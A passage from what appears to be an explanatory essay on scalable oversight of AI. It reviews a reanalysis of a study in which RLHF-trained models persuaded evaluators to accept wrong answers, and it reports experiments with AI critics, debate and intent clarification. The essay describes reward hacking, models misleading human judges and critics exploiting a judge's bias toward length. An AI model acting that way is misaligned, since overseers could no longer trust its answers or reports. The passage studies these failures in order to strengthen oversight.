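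In another run, Chandna and colleagues again left out some stories and shortened others, but kept the newer model and the new instructions. Accuracy stayed close to chance, as one would expect, but it no longer fell while the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains why the model couldn't learn the task, but apparently it doesn't by itself make accuracy fall as the reward rises. The researchers didn't find out whether the newer model or the new instructions made the difference.

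The original researchers replied that they had designed the reward models with these flaws to imitate weak supervision, in which people don't have time to check a long article, and that they never instructed or rewarded a model to deceive people. They added that many developers cut long texts to save computing power, and that a reward a model can exploit doesn't make the resulting behaviour intentional.

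Part of this reply is convincing. Developers do train on judgments from people who haven't read everything, and training can encourage deception without anyone intending it. But the human evaluators in the study had three minutes to search the story, while the reward model had no access to it, which is a much more extreme handicap. Chandna and colleagues also object that the paper never mentions these choices. An appendix table does list the reward model's inputs without the story, but it lists the policy's inputs the same way, even though the policy saw part of the story. A reader could therefore hardly have noticed that the reward model saw none of it.

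The finding that people accepted far more wrong answers from these trained models still stands, and Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat that part of the study. But the reading results no longer support the claim that ordinary RLHF would have a similar effect. They show what can happen when the reward depends almost entirely on how an argument sounds, which is close to the situation Lang and colleagues analyse. The repaired run also fits that analysis, since the model learned to answer correctly once the reward model could check its claims.

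The programming result has held up better, though nobody has rerun it. The experiment's code cut about a third of the puzzle descriptions and limited program length, which may have encouraged dense programs, but Chandna and colleagues think this probably doesn't explain most of the effect. Requiring programs to pass two easy tests is also a fairly realistic stand-in for a hurried reviewer's check. Still, 18.3 points is not a good estimate for current models, which are far more capable and are trained differently. Chandna and colleagues accept the general danger, and ChatGPT's flattery is better evidence that it occurs in real products.

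### Showing evaluators more

The white lines in the scene helped people check the robot's work themselves. For long texts and programs, the main proposal is to have AI models help evaluators by finding evidence, criticising answers or arguing both sides. *FindTheFlaws* (2025) describes an encouraging early experiment in which evaluators who read AI-written critiques of summaries found about 50% more flaws than they did unaided.

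In later studies, results depend heavily on what kind of help evaluators get. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), people checked 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini for factual accuracy. An AI checker that searched the web was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 80.6% for the majority vote of several people. But on the 280 sentences where the checker was least confident, people were right 71.3% of the time and the checker 60.5%. Leaving those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, and it rose to 91.3% when people also saw the checker's search results and selected quotations.

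Showing people more of the checker's output didn't help. When they also saw its reasoning and verdict, they did very well on sentences the checker had judged correctly, but significantly worse than unaided people on sentences it had misjudged. Quotations without a verdict helped on the correctly judged sentences and did no harm on the others. This is a good reason to give evaluators evidence instead of conclusions, at least on questions where the AI is unsure.

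In a later round, however, the evaluators had become better at the task, and the quotations no longer significantly improved their accuracy. The version with reasoning, verdict and confidence score now made them less accurate. An assistant that helps beginners may need replacing once they have some practice.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) report less encouraging results in *Confirmation bias*. They told participants that a model was usually but not always right, and found that two simple kinds of help gave no overall advantage. Reading arguments for both possible answers did improve accuracy when the model was wrong. In a second study, people researched the model's answers online, half of them with guidance from the model. Both groups became more confident in the answers, even when they were false.

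### Letting two models argue

In a debate, two AI models defend opposite answers, and a person or a weaker model decides between them. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, collected 507 human judgments about little-known scientific and technical developments. By design, roughly half the participants started with a false belief about the topic. Reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Accuracy was about 50% after a conversation with a single adviser assigned to argue for either the true or the false answer.

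The 57.6% result is still only modestly better than the 50% expected from guessing. Combining several people's votes, weighted by confidence, raised it to 65.3%. Jain and colleagues also tried a one-round debate, which neither helped nor harmed their fact-checkers. The fact-checkers could look things up themselves, so the debate may have had less to add.

Debate was less reliable when AI models acted as judges. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the drop could be due to chance. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) offers a partial explanation, finding that a weak judge gained from a critic only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. In those cases, the judge mostly adopted the critic's view.

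People may also find it easier to judge a criticism than to solve the problem. In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025), a small model correctly answered 46.1% of a set of maths exam questions. People who criticised its answers were right 53.1% of the time. People who judged criticisms of the answers were right 56.3% of the time, and they were more confident and often faster.

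These experiments all measure single judgments. Wen and colleagues' result raises a harder problem, because a policy in training is rewarded for approval over thousands of attempts and will find whatever its judge overlooks. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested a critic under these conditions in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a Gemini model on maths problems, with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. Without a critic, the judge's approval kept rising while the share of correct answers peaked and then fell.

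In the other version, the model also learned to act as a critic, which received a higher reward when the judge rejected the solution. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% instead of 72.6% and stayed near its peak. Training on the true answers reached 77.3%, so adding the critic closed about 45% of the gap. The stability probably matters more than the two-point gain, because developers without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked and so when to stop training.

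In early trials, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time because length swayed the judge. Kenton and colleagues stopped this by limiting objections to 150 words, which sometimes leaves a critic too little room to explain a real error. The study used no human judges, so it remains open whether a trained critic would protect people in the same way or learn to exploit their weaknesses.

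### Wrong answers and misread requests

Nearly all the evidence that this help works comes from questions whose meaning nobody disputes, such as whether a sentence is accurate or what the answer to a maths problem is. Misread requests are different because the model's answer may be flawless for the task it inferred.

In the "Clean up this file" example, a critic that, like the model, takes the request to mean formatting will check the tidied spreadsheet's dates and columns and find nothing wrong. Searching for evidence won't help, since no web page records what this user meant. Two debaters could defend the two readings, which might alert an evaluator who had thought of only one, but neither could prove which was right. A critic can catch a misreading if the conversation contains a clue the model ignored, such as an earlier complaint about duplicate invitations, though the studies above don't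 test this.

Jain and colleagues expect people to remain necessary partly because people are by definition the better judges of their own preferences. That is true of the user, but an evaluator who has to guess what a stranger meant has no such advantage and may well make the same mistake as the model.

*Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) gives the example of a request for a program that removes duplicates from a list of numbers. Given the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, a program could keep one copy of each number and return 1, 2, 3, 4, or it could remove every number that occurs more than once and return 1, 3, 4. Both programs run without errors, and a reviewer who checked only the code could approve either.

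Lahiri describes a system called TiCoder that shows the user such differences. It generates several candidate programs, looks for inputs on which their outputs differ, and asks the user whether a particular output is right. It then discards the programs that are inconsistent with the user's reply. The list 1, 2, 3 would be useless as an input, because programs for both readings return it unchanged.

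In a study with 15 professional developers, this help raised the share of AI-written programs they evaluated correctly from 40% to 84%, and they found the work less demanding. The study was small and used benchmark problems rather than the developers' own projects. Still, the gain is far larger than in the fact-checking and debate experiments, perhaps because a concrete example lets people recognise what they want without reading the code.

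If all the candidate programs are based on the same interpretation of the task, their outputs won't disagree, just as the scores of reward models that share a mistake won't. For example, if every candidate keeps one copy of each number, no disagreement will prompt TiCoder to ask about repeated numbers, even if the user wanted every copy of them removed.
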